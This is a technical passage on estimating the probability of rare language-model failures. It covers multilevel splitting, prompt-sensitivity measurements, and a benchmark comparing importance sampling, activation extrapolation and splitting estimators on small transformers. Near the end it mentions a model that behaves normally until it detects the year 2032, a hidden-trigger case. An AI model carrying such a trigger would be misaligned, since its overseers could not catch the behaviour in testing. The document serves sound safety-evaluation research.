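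In the standard design, by Gábor Tardos, the bits of a codeword are independent, each with its own probability of being 1. An algorithm can therefore redraw some of them without changing the base distribution, as with independent tokens. The score is a sum with one term per bit, so in a long code, changing a single bit usually changes the score only a little.

The probability of accusing any given innocent buyer must be very small because the distributor tests every buyer. The slides *Tardos fingerprinting code* explain that the tolerated probability of accusing anyone innocent must be divided by the number of users. With a million users and a tolerance of one in a thousand, this leaves 10⁻⁹ per user. Cérou, Furon and Guyader point out that a lower error probability requires a longer code, so designers who know the probability only roughly may choose the wrong length.

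*Estimating the minimal length of Tardos code* (Furon, Pérez-Freire and colleagues, 2010) estimates the probability of accusing an innocent user and the probability of missing all the pirates, and derives code lengths far shorter than those from earlier theoretical bounds. *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation* (Cérou, del Moral and colleagues, 2013) reports that adaptive splitting performed close to its theoretical ideal on watermarking and fingerprinting problems. Only the fingerprinting results are evidence about discrete inputs, since watermark detectors usually work on real-valued signals.

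### Ten symbols from an alphabet of ten

In one simple case, every quantity can be computed by hand. The input is ten symbols drawn independently and uniformly from an alphabet of ten. The rare event, an exact match with a fixed target sequence, has probability p = 10⁻¹⁰. The score is the number of matching positions, with one level at each whole number.

The number of matches has a binomial distribution, which gives the conditional probabilities p_k below. The last column is each level's contribution to N times the relative variance, assuming ideal moves.

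| Matches required | Probability of at least this many | Conditional probability p_k | (1 − p_k)/p_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.405 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.0702 | 0.266 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.0128 | 0.182 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.00163 | 0.128 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.090 | 10.1 |
| 7 | 9.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 15.1 |
| 8 | 3.74 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.041 | 23.4 |
| 9 | 9.10 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.024 | 40.1 |
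| 10 | 1.00 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.011 | 90.0 |

The contributions add up to about 195, so the relative variance is about 195/N, compared with 10¹⁰/N for direct sampling. Reaching a 10 percent error takes 19,500 particles, or 195,000 draws over the ten levels. Direct sampling would need 10¹² draws.

With an ideal continuous score, the relative variance would be about 23/N, so the ties increase it by a factor of about 8.5 for the same number of particles. For the same number of draws, the factor is only about 3.5, because the continuous version makes more draws per particle. Nearly half of the 195 comes from the last step, which goes from the 91 sequences with at least nine matches to the target alone, with no possible level in between.

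The ideal moves in this calculation are easy to approximate. Suppose a move redraws one random position and keeps the change if the sequence stays above the level. When nine matches are required, each move turns a near miss into the target with probability 1/100 and leaves the target unchanged with probability 1/10. After three moves, a particle that started at a near miss is at the target with probability 0.0110, and one that started at the target is there with probability 0.0117, compared with the ideal value of 1/91, or 0.0110.

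This happens even though about nine in ten moves leave a near miss unchanged, and a near miss with a wrong third symbol can only become one with a wrong fifth symbol by passing through the target. Full mixing would therefore take on the order of 100 moves. But all near misses are equally likely to become the target, so the estimate doesn't depend on which one a particle is at.

### The same problem with other scores

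Suppose the score is 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise, instead of the number of matches. The inputs, the base distribution and the rare event are unchanged, but there is only one step, with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Its contribution is about 10¹⁰, the same as for direct sampling, so splitting no longer has any advantage.

A score that checks only whether the first five symbols are right, and then whether all ten are, has two steps, each with probability 10⁻⁵, and a relative variance of about 200,000/N. Counting correct symbols from the left until the first error gives ten steps, each with probability 1/10, and a relative variance of about 90/N. This variance is lower than for counting all matches because the steps have equal probabilities.

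A graded score can also lead the algorithm away from the target. Suppose a decoy sequence differs from the target at every position, and the score is the number of matches with the decoy, capped at 9, except that the target scores 10. The conditional probabilities are almost the same as in the table, with 1/92 instead of 1/91 at the last step, so ideal moves would again give a relative variance of about 195/N.

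However, the method fails with moves that change one symbol. The particles gather around the decoy, and once the level requires two matches, no single change turns any other allowed sequence into the target. A run can find the target only if a particle lands on it by chance early on, so the relative variance is of the same order as for direct sampling. A table of conditional probabilities would not reveal this problem, which depends on whether sequences that score 9 are close to one that scores 10.

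### When the moves are too weak

Botev and Kroese tested their algorithm on nearly the same problem with an alphabet of two, estimating the probability that n fair coins all land heads. For n from 20 to 100, every estimate was within 8 percent of the exact value, 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 100, they used about ten million samples and obtained 7.7 × 10⁻³¹, compared with the exact value of 7.9 × 10⁻³¹.

They also tried a fixed-effort version, which keeps the same number of particles at every level, as most splitting algorithms do. Its relative error was roughly 4 to 50 times larger for n up to 50, and from n = 60 it failed completely because no particles reached the last level. Raising the total from one million samples to ten million did not help.

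The fixed-effort version applies the move once to each copy of a survivor, while the successful version applies it repeatedly to a single particle and keeps every state it passes through. If both update the coins in a fixed order, as in the satisfiability example, this difference can explain the fixed-effort version's failure. Suppose that at least n − 1 heads are required and a particle has its one tail at position i. One pass through the coins leaves all earlier coins as heads, because a second tail would fall below the level. Coin i becomes heads with probability 1/2, and each later coin then has a one-half chance of becoming the new tail. The pass therefore ends with all heads with probability 2^−(n−i+1), which is 1/2 if the tail is last but less than one in a million if it is 20 or more places before the end.

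A single pass thus gives most survivors almost no chance of succeeding. Each pass moves the tail right by one position on average, so a chain of about 60 passes can carry it across 60 coins. Updating the coins in random order would also avoid the problem, because every position of the tail would then be equally good. On the twelve satisfiability instances, the fixed-effort version's errors were about 1.6 to 25 times larger.

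### Hard instances

In their 2008 paper, Botev and Kroese also used splitting for optimization, by raising the level until it stopped improving. For example, they searched for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, using a move that reverses part of the route. On a benchmark with 101 cities, the best of ten runs found a route of length 643, while the shortest has length 629. With the same settings, splitting found the shortest route on several other problems with 100 or more cities.

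Another task was to assign facilities to locations to minimize the total cost of transport between them. On a problem with 20 facilities and about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments, none of ten runs with 1,000 particles got below 2,352, although the known minimum is 2,298. On one with 90 facilities and about 10¹³⁸ possible assignments, all ten runs found the minimum. The size of the space is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, though the comparison is not exact because each particle made 900 swap attempts per level on the larger problem and only 20 on the smaller one.

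If the ten runs on the smaller problem had been used to estimate the fraction of assignments with a cost of at most 2,298, all ten would have given zero, an extreme case of apparent bias. More particles or more moves might have reached the minimum, but a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell when there are enough.

### What a language model may lack

In the problems where splitting worked well, the score rises in many small steps, and high-scoring sequences tend to be close to ones that score slightly higher. Each additional match or satisfied clause brings a sequence closer to a solution. A logit difference also takes many values, but a prompt with a high logit difference may be far from any prompt that fails, as the decoy is.

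The scores also took very little computation. Botev and Kroese updated the score of an ordering after a swap with a little arithmetic, without recomputing the sum. In a satisfiability problem, changing a variable affects only the clauses that contain it. The run on 75 variables made about 200 million score updates. With the same number of language model evaluations, direct sampling could estimate a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to within 10 percent, so a splitting run of this size would be worthwhile only for rarer events.

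Finally, the exact conditional distributions were easy to calculate. Updating a true-or-false variable requires at most one new score, because the score for its current value is already known. An exact update of a token requires a new score for every token in the vocabulary except the current one.

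## Measurements: how model outputs respond to small edits of the text

Splitting worked on the counting puzzles because a sequence with a high score usually had neighbors that scored slightly higher. Whether prompts have such neighbors depends on the model and can be determined only by measurement. A score is jagged, or rugged, if neighboring inputs often have very different scores.

### How to measure jaggedness

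To measure how a model's score responds to small edits, one can draw prompts from the base distribution, redraw one random token in each, and record the score before and after. The differences show how large a typical change is and how often an edit changes nothing. If the scores have standard deviation σ and the correlation between old and new scores is ρ, the mean squared change is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Editing more tokens at once shows how ρ falls with edit distance. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), which is about choosing piano fingerings, uses the same ideas. It measures a landscape's ruggedness by the correlation between successive scores on a random walk, and calls the landscape neutral where small changes leave the result the same.

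For independent tokens, ρ also shows how strongly the tokens interact. Any score is then a sum of uncorrelated parts, some depending on one token, some on a pair, and so on. Redrawing one of k positions affects a part that depends on j tokens with probability j/k, and the part's new value is then uncorrelated with its old one. Otherwise the part stays the same. Therefore

ρ = 1 − m/k

where m is the average number of tokens per part, weighted by each part's share of the variance. For ten-token prompts, ρ is 0.9 if every token contributes separately and 0.8 if all the variance comes from pairs.

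As an extreme case, Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that changes unpredictably with any edit. A score based on this output has a ρ of practically zero, so the neighbors of a high-scoring prompt score no higher than random prompts. If one prompt in a million reaches a given level, only one move in a million succeeds, and splitting has no advantage over direct sampling.

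When a model samples its answers at random, part of any difference between its answers to two prompts is due to chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measures this chance variation by drawing several answers to the original prompt. It then replaces one token with its nearest neighbor in embedding space and checks whether the answers shift by more than chance would explain. *ReJump* (2025) divides the standard deviation across three wordings of a prompt by the standard deviation across three random seeds. Each standard deviation comes from only three values, so the ratio is imprecise. Even if wording and seed caused equal variation, the ratio would fall outside the range from 0.23 to 4.4 about a tenth of the time, assuming normally distributed values.

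### What jaggedness does to splitting

Large score changes lower the acceptance rate. The earlier estimate that about 16 percent of moves succeed on a ten-token prompt at the 10⁻⁹ level assumed that every token contributes separately, which gives ρ = 0.9. If ρ is 0.8, the same approximation gives about 4 percent. Using more moves per level can make up for a loss of this size.

Plateaus, by contrast, raise the acceptance rate. If 98 percent of edits leave the score unchanged, at least 98 percent of moves are accepted, but a particle needs about 50 moves on average before its score changes. The levels also give the algorithm little guidance, as with a judge's coarse grades. A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove that the score is a good one. One benefit of plateaus is that particles can move across them to texts from which they can reach higher scores.

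Isolated peaks are the most dangerous pattern because ρ doesn't reveal them. Since ρ is an average over ordinary prompts, it can be close to 1 even if every failing prompt is surrounded by prompts with unremarkable scores. With 1,000 particles and 100 moves each, a run tests at most 100,000 new prompts at a level. If failures make up one in ten million of the prompts above that level and the score doesn't help locate them, about 99 percent of runs find none. Measurements for splitting should therefore start from prompts that already score highly, such as the surviving particles at each level.

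### Flipped answers and small margins

Most published measurements record whether a model's answer changes, which can be very different from how much its logits change. If the top token's logit leads the second's by 0.1, an edit that changes this margin to −0.1 flips the answer under argmax decoding, although a logit-difference score has moved by only 0.2. Another edit can raise a rare target token's logit from 12 below the top logit to 4 below without changing the answer. A study that records only answers would count the first edit as a robustness failure and miss the second, even though the second is a huge jump for splitting.

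Some evidence suggests that answers flip mostly where margins are small. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work by Salinas and colleagues, who found that a model's confidence in its output correlates with the output's stability across prompts.

If a small edit to the prompt changes one early token under argmax decoding, the rest of a long answer may be completely different, and so may a judge's grade for it. On the same prompts, a model's logit score can therefore change smoothly while its judge score jumps.

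### Prompt formats in 2023

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. Among ten random formats for the same task, the best and worst typically differed by 7.5 percentage points in accuracy. The largest difference they found for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

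The same paper also measured the effect of single changes, such as replacing one kind of separator, with 30 changes for each task. When scoring required the output to begin with the exact expected answer, 24 percent of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When scoring only checked whether the model ranked the right answer above the other valid options, the share fell to 11 percent. More than half of these large shifts in accuracy therefore depended on the scoring method.

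A 5-point change in accuracy may correspond to a small change in the logits. If the margins between right and wrong answers are normally distributed across questions, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 logits, shifting every margin by a quarter of a logit changes accuracy by 5 points. But in one reported example, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. With the same spread of margins, this would take a shift of more than 5 logits, so at least some format changes probably cause large jumps in the logits.

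Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy keeps moving in the same direction along a path of edits. For 24 tasks, they took 300 sequences of three formats, each one change away from the last, and measured accuracy on 250 questions per format. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4 percent of the sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 percent for the others. The rate expected for three unrelated numbers is 33.3 percent. They conclude that local search may not work well on prompt formats.

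This result is weaker than it looks. Even on a perfectly smooth landscape, the share would be only about half, because two random edits are as likely to have effects in opposite directions as in the same direction. Measurement noise lowers it toward a third. If two formats give different answers to a tenth of the questions, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, which may be as large as the effect of many of the edits.

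These edits also change more than one token, because a new separator replaces the old one everywhere, including in the worked examples. If the prompt has five examples and one question, each with two fields, a single format change replaces 12 separators. Accuracy is also an average over many questions, while a splitting algorithm needs the score of a single input.

### Newer models

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid answer matching and log-likelihood scoring, which can both mark a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases it differently. They tested seven models, including ones from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and concluded that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed.

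The finding about log-likelihood matters most for splitting, because a logit difference is the same kind of score. If an edit makes a model switch from "Yes" to "Sure", the logit difference for "Yes" falls even though the answer means the same thing. So when the failure is defined by meaning, small edits change the score more abruptly than they change the behavior. This problem doesn't arise when the failure is defined as producing one particular token, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

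*ReasonIF* (2025) offers a smaller piece of evidence for robustness, since changing the prompt made no significant difference to how well three reasoning models followed instructions while reasoning. By contrast, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* cites work by Cao and colleagues in which even strong open models did much worse on the least favorable wording of a prompt, and that wording was hard to predict. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be robust to most wordings and still fail badly on a few, which are the ones that matter for rare-event estimation.

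Some studies of prompt sensitivity also make large changes to the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares five variants of each prompt. For reasoning tasks, one variant adds three worked examples and another includes an instruction to think step by step, which changes how the model reaches its answer as well as the wording of the prompt.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested edits closer to those a splitting algorithm makes. They studied 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, using 500 examples from each of five datasets. Some edits replaced a single token of the prompt template with a synonym. They measured how far each edit moved the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer.

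In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, replacing a token in the second half of the template moved the hidden states further than replacing one in the first half, while in the largest Qwen model the first half had the larger effect. If score changes follow the same pattern, a splitting algorithm could use position as a crude substitute for step size by editing the less influential positions more often. The moves stay invariant as long as the probability of choosing each position is fixed in advance.

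In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden states more than changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation did, and word-for-word paraphrases moved them least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a typing error can split a word into different tokens. An edit that looks small to a reader may therefore move the hidden states a lot.

They then combine these distances with gradients to get an upper bound on how much the log-probability of the next token can change. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of differently worded prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the bound was large, but a large upper bound doesn't show that the log-probability changes much. The norms of hidden states tend to increase from layer to layer in such models, which may account for part of the growth in distance.

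They also analyzed the logits more directly, with a regression that predicts the next token's logit from the template and the question. In nine of the 11 models, the choice among 12 templates explained much more of the variation than the choice of question did. Wording can therefore change a logit a lot, but the regression compares whole templates, so it doesn't measure how much of the change a single token causes.

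### Landscapes of whole prompts

Researchers who search for better prompts have borrowed the idea of a fitness landscape from evolutionary biology, where the height at each prompt is its accuracy. They usually measure the distance between two prompts by the angle between their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Two prompts can be close by this measure even if many of their tokens differ.

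Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, asked Llama 3.2 to find errors in short statements using two sets of prompts. The first set of 1,024 combined a fixed sentence with every subset of ten error types to look for. For the second set of 1,000, an algorithm generated prompts that were as different from one another as possible. In the first set, the correlation between the accuracies of two prompts fell smoothly as the distance between them grew. In the second, it was low for the closest pairs, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell again. Hintze concludes that the landscape is smooth or rugged depending on which prompts are sampled.

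The landscape was smooth but not strongly correlated, since the plotted correlations in the first set hardly exceed 0.15 even at short distances. Noise may explain part of this, because the model's answers were partly random, a second model graded them, and most prompts in this set had nearly the same accuracy.

Hintze also simulated a user who improves a bad prompt in small steps, by moving at random to other prompts in the same set within a given distance. In the first set, steps of at most 0.063 were enough to raise the best accuracy found from 0.458 to 0.61. In the second, the best accuracy stayed at about 0.086 until steps of 0.4 to 0.5 were allowed, and then jumped to 0.54. But the closest prompts in the second set are 0.102 apart, so smaller steps could not reach another prompt. Small steps therefore failed partly because of how the algorithm spread out the prompts, so the result doesn't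 show that small edits to them would fail.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured three landscapes with DeepSeek-V3.1, using prompts that another model had written while trying to improve accuracy. They computed the semivariogram, which is half the average squared difference in accuracy between prompts at each distance, and fitted a curve to it. The fitted curves imply these correlations.

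| Task | Prompts | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Carrying out tasks in apps | 58 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labeling financial terms | 96 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Jaggedness therefore varies a lot between tasks, even for one model. These correlations probably overstate how smooth the landscapes are at short range. The fitted curve includes a minimum difference in accuracy between almost identical prompts. Zhu and colleagues treat this difference as measurement noise and leave it out of the correlations, but it would also include any real jumps caused by tiny edits. The prompts had also all been among the best at some stage of the search, so the sample provides little information about bad ones.

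### Predicting a token swap from a gradient

Gradient-guided moves can work on a jagged score if the gradient shows which swaps will raise it. This depends on the score's curvature. Replacing a token moves the one-hot input a distance of √2, so if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gradient-based estimate of the change in score is off by at most L. This bound is of little use if L is 10 logits and most swaps change the score by 1.

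The gradient can predict the effect of a swap accurately even when tokens interact. If the score is a product of one number that depends on the first token and another that depends on the second, the gradient predicts every one-token swap exactly and fails only when both tokens change. Saturation is a bigger problem. Suppose part of the score is 8/(1 + e^(−z)), and a swap would raise z from −6 to 6. The score would rise by 7.96, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.24 because the curve is almost flat at z = −6. A sampler relying on that prediction would miss one of the most useful swaps available.

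Wu and Hilton provide indirect evidence from two samplers that use gradients as linear estimates of a token's effect on the target logit. One averages the gradients over many prompts and chooses each token independently. The other recomputes the gradient at the current prompt and changes one token at a time. Averaging gave better probability estimates on their smaller models, and recomputing gave better ones on the larger models. They believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate by a linear function and depend more on interactions between tokens. But the samplers also differ in other ways, and an accurate final estimate doesn't show that the gradients predicted each token's effect accurately. Liu and Chu assume that a linear approximation holds and acknowledge that this may introduce errors.

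A direct test of the gradient would compare its predicted score changes with the actual changes for a few thousand random swaps. The test should also report results separately for the swaps with the highest predicted changes, since a guided sampler mostly proposes those. For splitting, the test should use prompts that score above a level, because the gradient may be less reliable there than on ordinary prompts.

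### Mixing inside a level

Accuracy changes across prompt formats show what one edit does to an ordinary prompt. They do not measure mixing inside a level, which depends on where a long series of edits can lead if every prompt along the way must stay above the level. Mixing can be better or worse than the effects of single edits suggest. In the ten-symbol matching problem, a few moves were enough even though most of them failed. In the example with AB and BA, particles could never cross between the two groups, however freely the rest of the prompt varied.

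None of these studies measures mixing inside a level. Hintze's random walks come closest because they take a series of steps, but they accept every step, whether accuracy rises or falls.

Measuring how much the particles' prospects differ would be fairly simple. One could run 200 independent series of moves from each of 50 surviving particles at some level and record how often each particle's series end above the next level. If the moves mix well and a tenth of the series succeed on average, the 50 success rates should differ only by sampling noise, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Any variance beyond this noise, divided by the square of the average rate, is a one-level version of v_k, the term for unequal prospects in the variance formula. With 100 moves per series, the measurement takes a million model evaluations per level, and it would still miss a small region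 that none of the 50 particles had reached.

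## Experiments with known probabilities on small transformers

Measuring how a score responds to edits can only suggest whether an estimator will work; testing it directly requires rare events with known probabilities. Wu and Hilton built a benchmark of such events in 2024 for small transformers (the neural networks behind most current language models), and Parulekar and Liu used it in 2026 to test a splitting method. The two studies found different estimators to work best, mainly because the researchers handled the raw estimates differently before comparing them.

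### The benchmark

The three models have one, two and four layers and represent text internally as vectors of 512 numbers. The task is the random-prompt problem with argmax decoding, and the rare event is that the model outputs a particular target token.

The eight base distributions include the random hexadecimal characters and English words mentioned earlier. Another starts with "He screamed" and continues with random fragments in capital letters, and another strings together pieces of computer code and ends with a colon. Within each distribution, the tokens are independent and every prompt has the same number of tokens, so the benchmark avoids the acceptance problems of autoregressive text and the complications of variable length. Because the distributions are over tokens rather than text, they may include token sequences that no typed text would produce.

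For each distribution and model, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) and counted how often it output each token. These counts gave a reference probability for every token in the vocabulary. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Each estimator could use about as much computation as 2¹⁶ = 65,536 forward passes (runs of the model on one prompt). With that many samples, direct sampling would estimate the probability as zero about half the time when the true value is 10⁻⁵, and almost always when it is 10⁻⁹.

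### Importance sampling over prompts

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution q(x), chosen to make failures more common, and corrects for the change with a weight:

p = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1(x fails)

Here p(x) is the base distribution, and 1(x fails) equals 1 if the target token has the largest logit and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased if q is fixed and can produce every failing prompt. Suppose the failure probability p is 10⁻⁹ and one draw in ten from q fails. The failing prompts then have an average weight of 10⁻⁸, and if their weights are all equal, the relative variance is only 9/N. Unequal weights increase it. If none of the N draws fails, the estimate is zero.

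Both methods tilt the base distribution toward prompts with a high score s(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(s(x)/T)

The temperature T controls the strength of the tilt. Lowering it makes high scores more common but also makes the weights more unequal. This form of tilt gives the best trade-off between a high average score and closeness to the base distribution, according to *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there.

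Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent and adjusts the distribution at each position. Let M_t(x) be the target token's logit. The probability of token v at position i becomes

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) × exp(s_i(v)/T)

where s_i(v) is the average gradient of M_t with respect to the one-hot entry for token v at position i. This average estimates how much the token contributes to the target's logit. If its value is 2 for one token and 0 for another, then at T = 1 the first token becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to the second as it was before. The average is over prompts drawn from q itself, so the algorithm has to improve the scores and the distribution together.

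Because q is a product over positions, the weights are easy to compute exactly, but q cannot favor combinations of tokens. In the earlier example, where the target requires the last two tokens to match, no single token is better than another on average, so ITGIS has no basis for adjusting q.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead uses the target's logit for the whole prompt as the score, so q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T). There is no direct way to sample from this distribution, so MHIS takes a random walk through prompts, using gradient-guided moves like those described earlier. Each move picks a random position, proposes a token there that should raise the target's logit according to the gradient, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings test.

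The weight of a prompt is p(x)/q(x) = Z × exp(−M_t(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) under the base distribution. The program also has to estimate Z from samples. MHIS raises only the target's logit, but failure requires that logit to exceed every other token's, so the walk can spend time on prompts where the target's logit is high and another token's is higher.

### Extrapolating from activations

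Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's activations on ordinary prompts and estimates how often parts of those activations would combine into a failure, without searching for failing prompts. Each activation is the last vector before the unembedding, the matrix that converts that vector into logits.

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activation for each.
2. Whiten the activations. This is a linear change of coordinates after which every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
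3. Choose a direction d and split each whitened activation u into a + b, where a lies along d and b is perpendicular to it.
4. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic activations.
5. Report the fraction of them for which the target token has the largest logit:

estimate = (1/n²) × number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ gives the target token

The 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion pairs, as many as the samples used to compute each reference probability. The program can count the successful pairs without checking each one. For a fixed b, requiring the target's logit to exceed every other token's gives linear inequalities in the position along d, so the successful positions form an interval. After sorting the a values once, the program can look up how many fall in the interval for each b.

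Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target. They want both parts to contribute about equally. If p is 10⁻⁹ and failure requires two independent conditions, each of probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, then about two of the 65,536 samples meet each condition, and about four pairs meet both. If part a alone had to reach a one-in-a-billion value, recombining parts would not help, because no sample would have such a value.

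QLD's weakness is that it treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose failure requires a large a and a favorable b, and each occurs in one prompt out of 1,000. QLD then estimates 10⁻⁶. The true probability could be 10⁻⁴ if the same word tends to cause both, or 10⁻⁹ if the two almost never occur together. Correlation is an average over all prompts, so it may not reveal either case.

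Wu and Hilton also tested a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the baseline, which was barely better than using one well-chosen estimate for every target. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones.

ARC still considers activation methods more promising in the long run, because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that makes the model fail. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

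### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), also works with activations but replaces QLD's recombination with the splitting procedure. It takes the activations from slightly earlier in the model, just before the final LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size. The particles can move freely there, whereas a small random step after LayerNorm would usually produce a vector that the model could never output at that point.

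1. Record the activations v for 65,536 random prompts and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and whiten each activation: u = A⁻¹(v − μ).
2. Choose a prior, a formula for the distribution of u. The default makes the 512 coordinates independent, each with a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. This is a bell-shaped distribution that produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does.
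3. Define the score of u by converting it back to an activation, applying LayerNorm and the unembedding, and subtracting the largest other logit from the target's. The failure threshold is zero.
4. Run the splitting procedure with 2,000 particles drawn from the recorded activations. Set each level at the 0.6 quantile of the current scores, so that 40 percent survive, and move each particle 900 times per level.

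The moves use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes

u′ = u + h × (gradient of log prior at u) + √(2h) × noise

where h is the step size and the noise is Gaussian. Each proposal then goes through the usual level check and Metropolis–Hastings test. The gradient in the method's name is therefore the gradient of the prior. For the Student-t prior it equals −6u/(5 + u²) in each coordinate, which pulls the particle gently back toward typical activations. It contains no information about which direction raises the target's logit. Only the rising levels push the particles toward failure.

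This design depends on kinds of continuity that text lacks. During the first 126 moves at each level, the algorithm adjusts the step size h until it accepts about 57 percent of proposals, the theoretical optimum for this sampler in high dimensions. It then fixes h so that the remaining moves leave the target distribution invariant. Whitening helps because a few coordinates of the raw activations vary far more than the rest, so a single step size would be too large for some coordinates and too small for others.

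In tuning runs on more common targets, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, random-walk moves gave a median loss 2.1 times as high as Langevin moves did, even with twice as many proposals. A Gaussian prior gave a median loss 5.1 times as high as the Student-t prior did.

### How the estimates compare

On the benchmark's rarest targets, ITGIS and MHIS often found no failing prompt and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but systematically overestimated the probabilities, most strongly for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS estimates were closer to the true values on average, but their errors varied more across targets. Within a single distribution and model, the standard deviation of the error in log₁₀ p ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS and from 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. A standard deviation of 1 on this scale means that tenfold errors are common.

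How good these profiles look depends on the loss, the formula that turns an error into a penalty. Let r be the estimate divided by the true probability. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, 1/r + ln r − 1, which penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates by the same factor. (ARC's summary inverts the ratio, which would penalize overestimates more.) Another option is the squared logarithm of r, which penalizes both equally.

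Both formulas are infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which has a parameter α that sets its asymmetry and a small constant ε that keeps it finite at zero. With ε = 0, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2 and the symmetric formula 2(√r + 1/√r − 2) at α = 1.5. The table shows the value of each loss for some typical errors, again with ε = 0.

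| Estimate | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-Power, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 47.7 | 992 | 59.3 |
| 10 times too low | 5.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too high | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too high | 47.7 | 5.9 | 59.3 |

Parulekar and Liu's average losses over the eight distributions were as follows.

| Model | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
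| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

With the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS beats QLD clearly on two models and narrowly on the third. It has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of distribution and model. The near tie on the two-layer model comes entirely from the hexadecimal prompts, where GA-AMLS scores 273 and QLD 66. Without them, GA-AMLS would average 19 and QLD 52. With α = 2, QLD has the lower loss in all 24 combinations, because this loss penalizes its overestimates only lightly, while a few severe underestimates account for most of the GA-AMLS average.

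None of the four methods is accurate by the standards of earlier sections. A loss of 17 at α = 1.5 corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 110 on every target, and a loss of 67 to a factor of about 1,300. Because all the reference probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, answering 10⁻⁷ for every target would never be off by more than a factor of 100. The loss would be at most 16.2 on any target, which is lower than every average in the first three rows. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a real user wouldn't know the range in advance and a few enormous errors can dominate an average. Still, although GA-AMLS does best of the four, its individual estimates can't be trusted to within a factor of ten.

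### Why the splitting estimates are off

The evidence suggests that imperfect mixing does not explain the errors. Parulekar and Liu repeated their runs five times for each of 264 combinations of target, distribution and model. The typical standard deviation between runs of GA-AMLS was at most 0.10 in log₁₀ p, or about 26 percent in p. The variance formula for ideal moves gives about 13 percent at p = 10⁻⁹ with 2,000 particles if 40 percent survive each level. Run-to-run variation made up at most 1.2 percent of the total variance of the errors in any setting.

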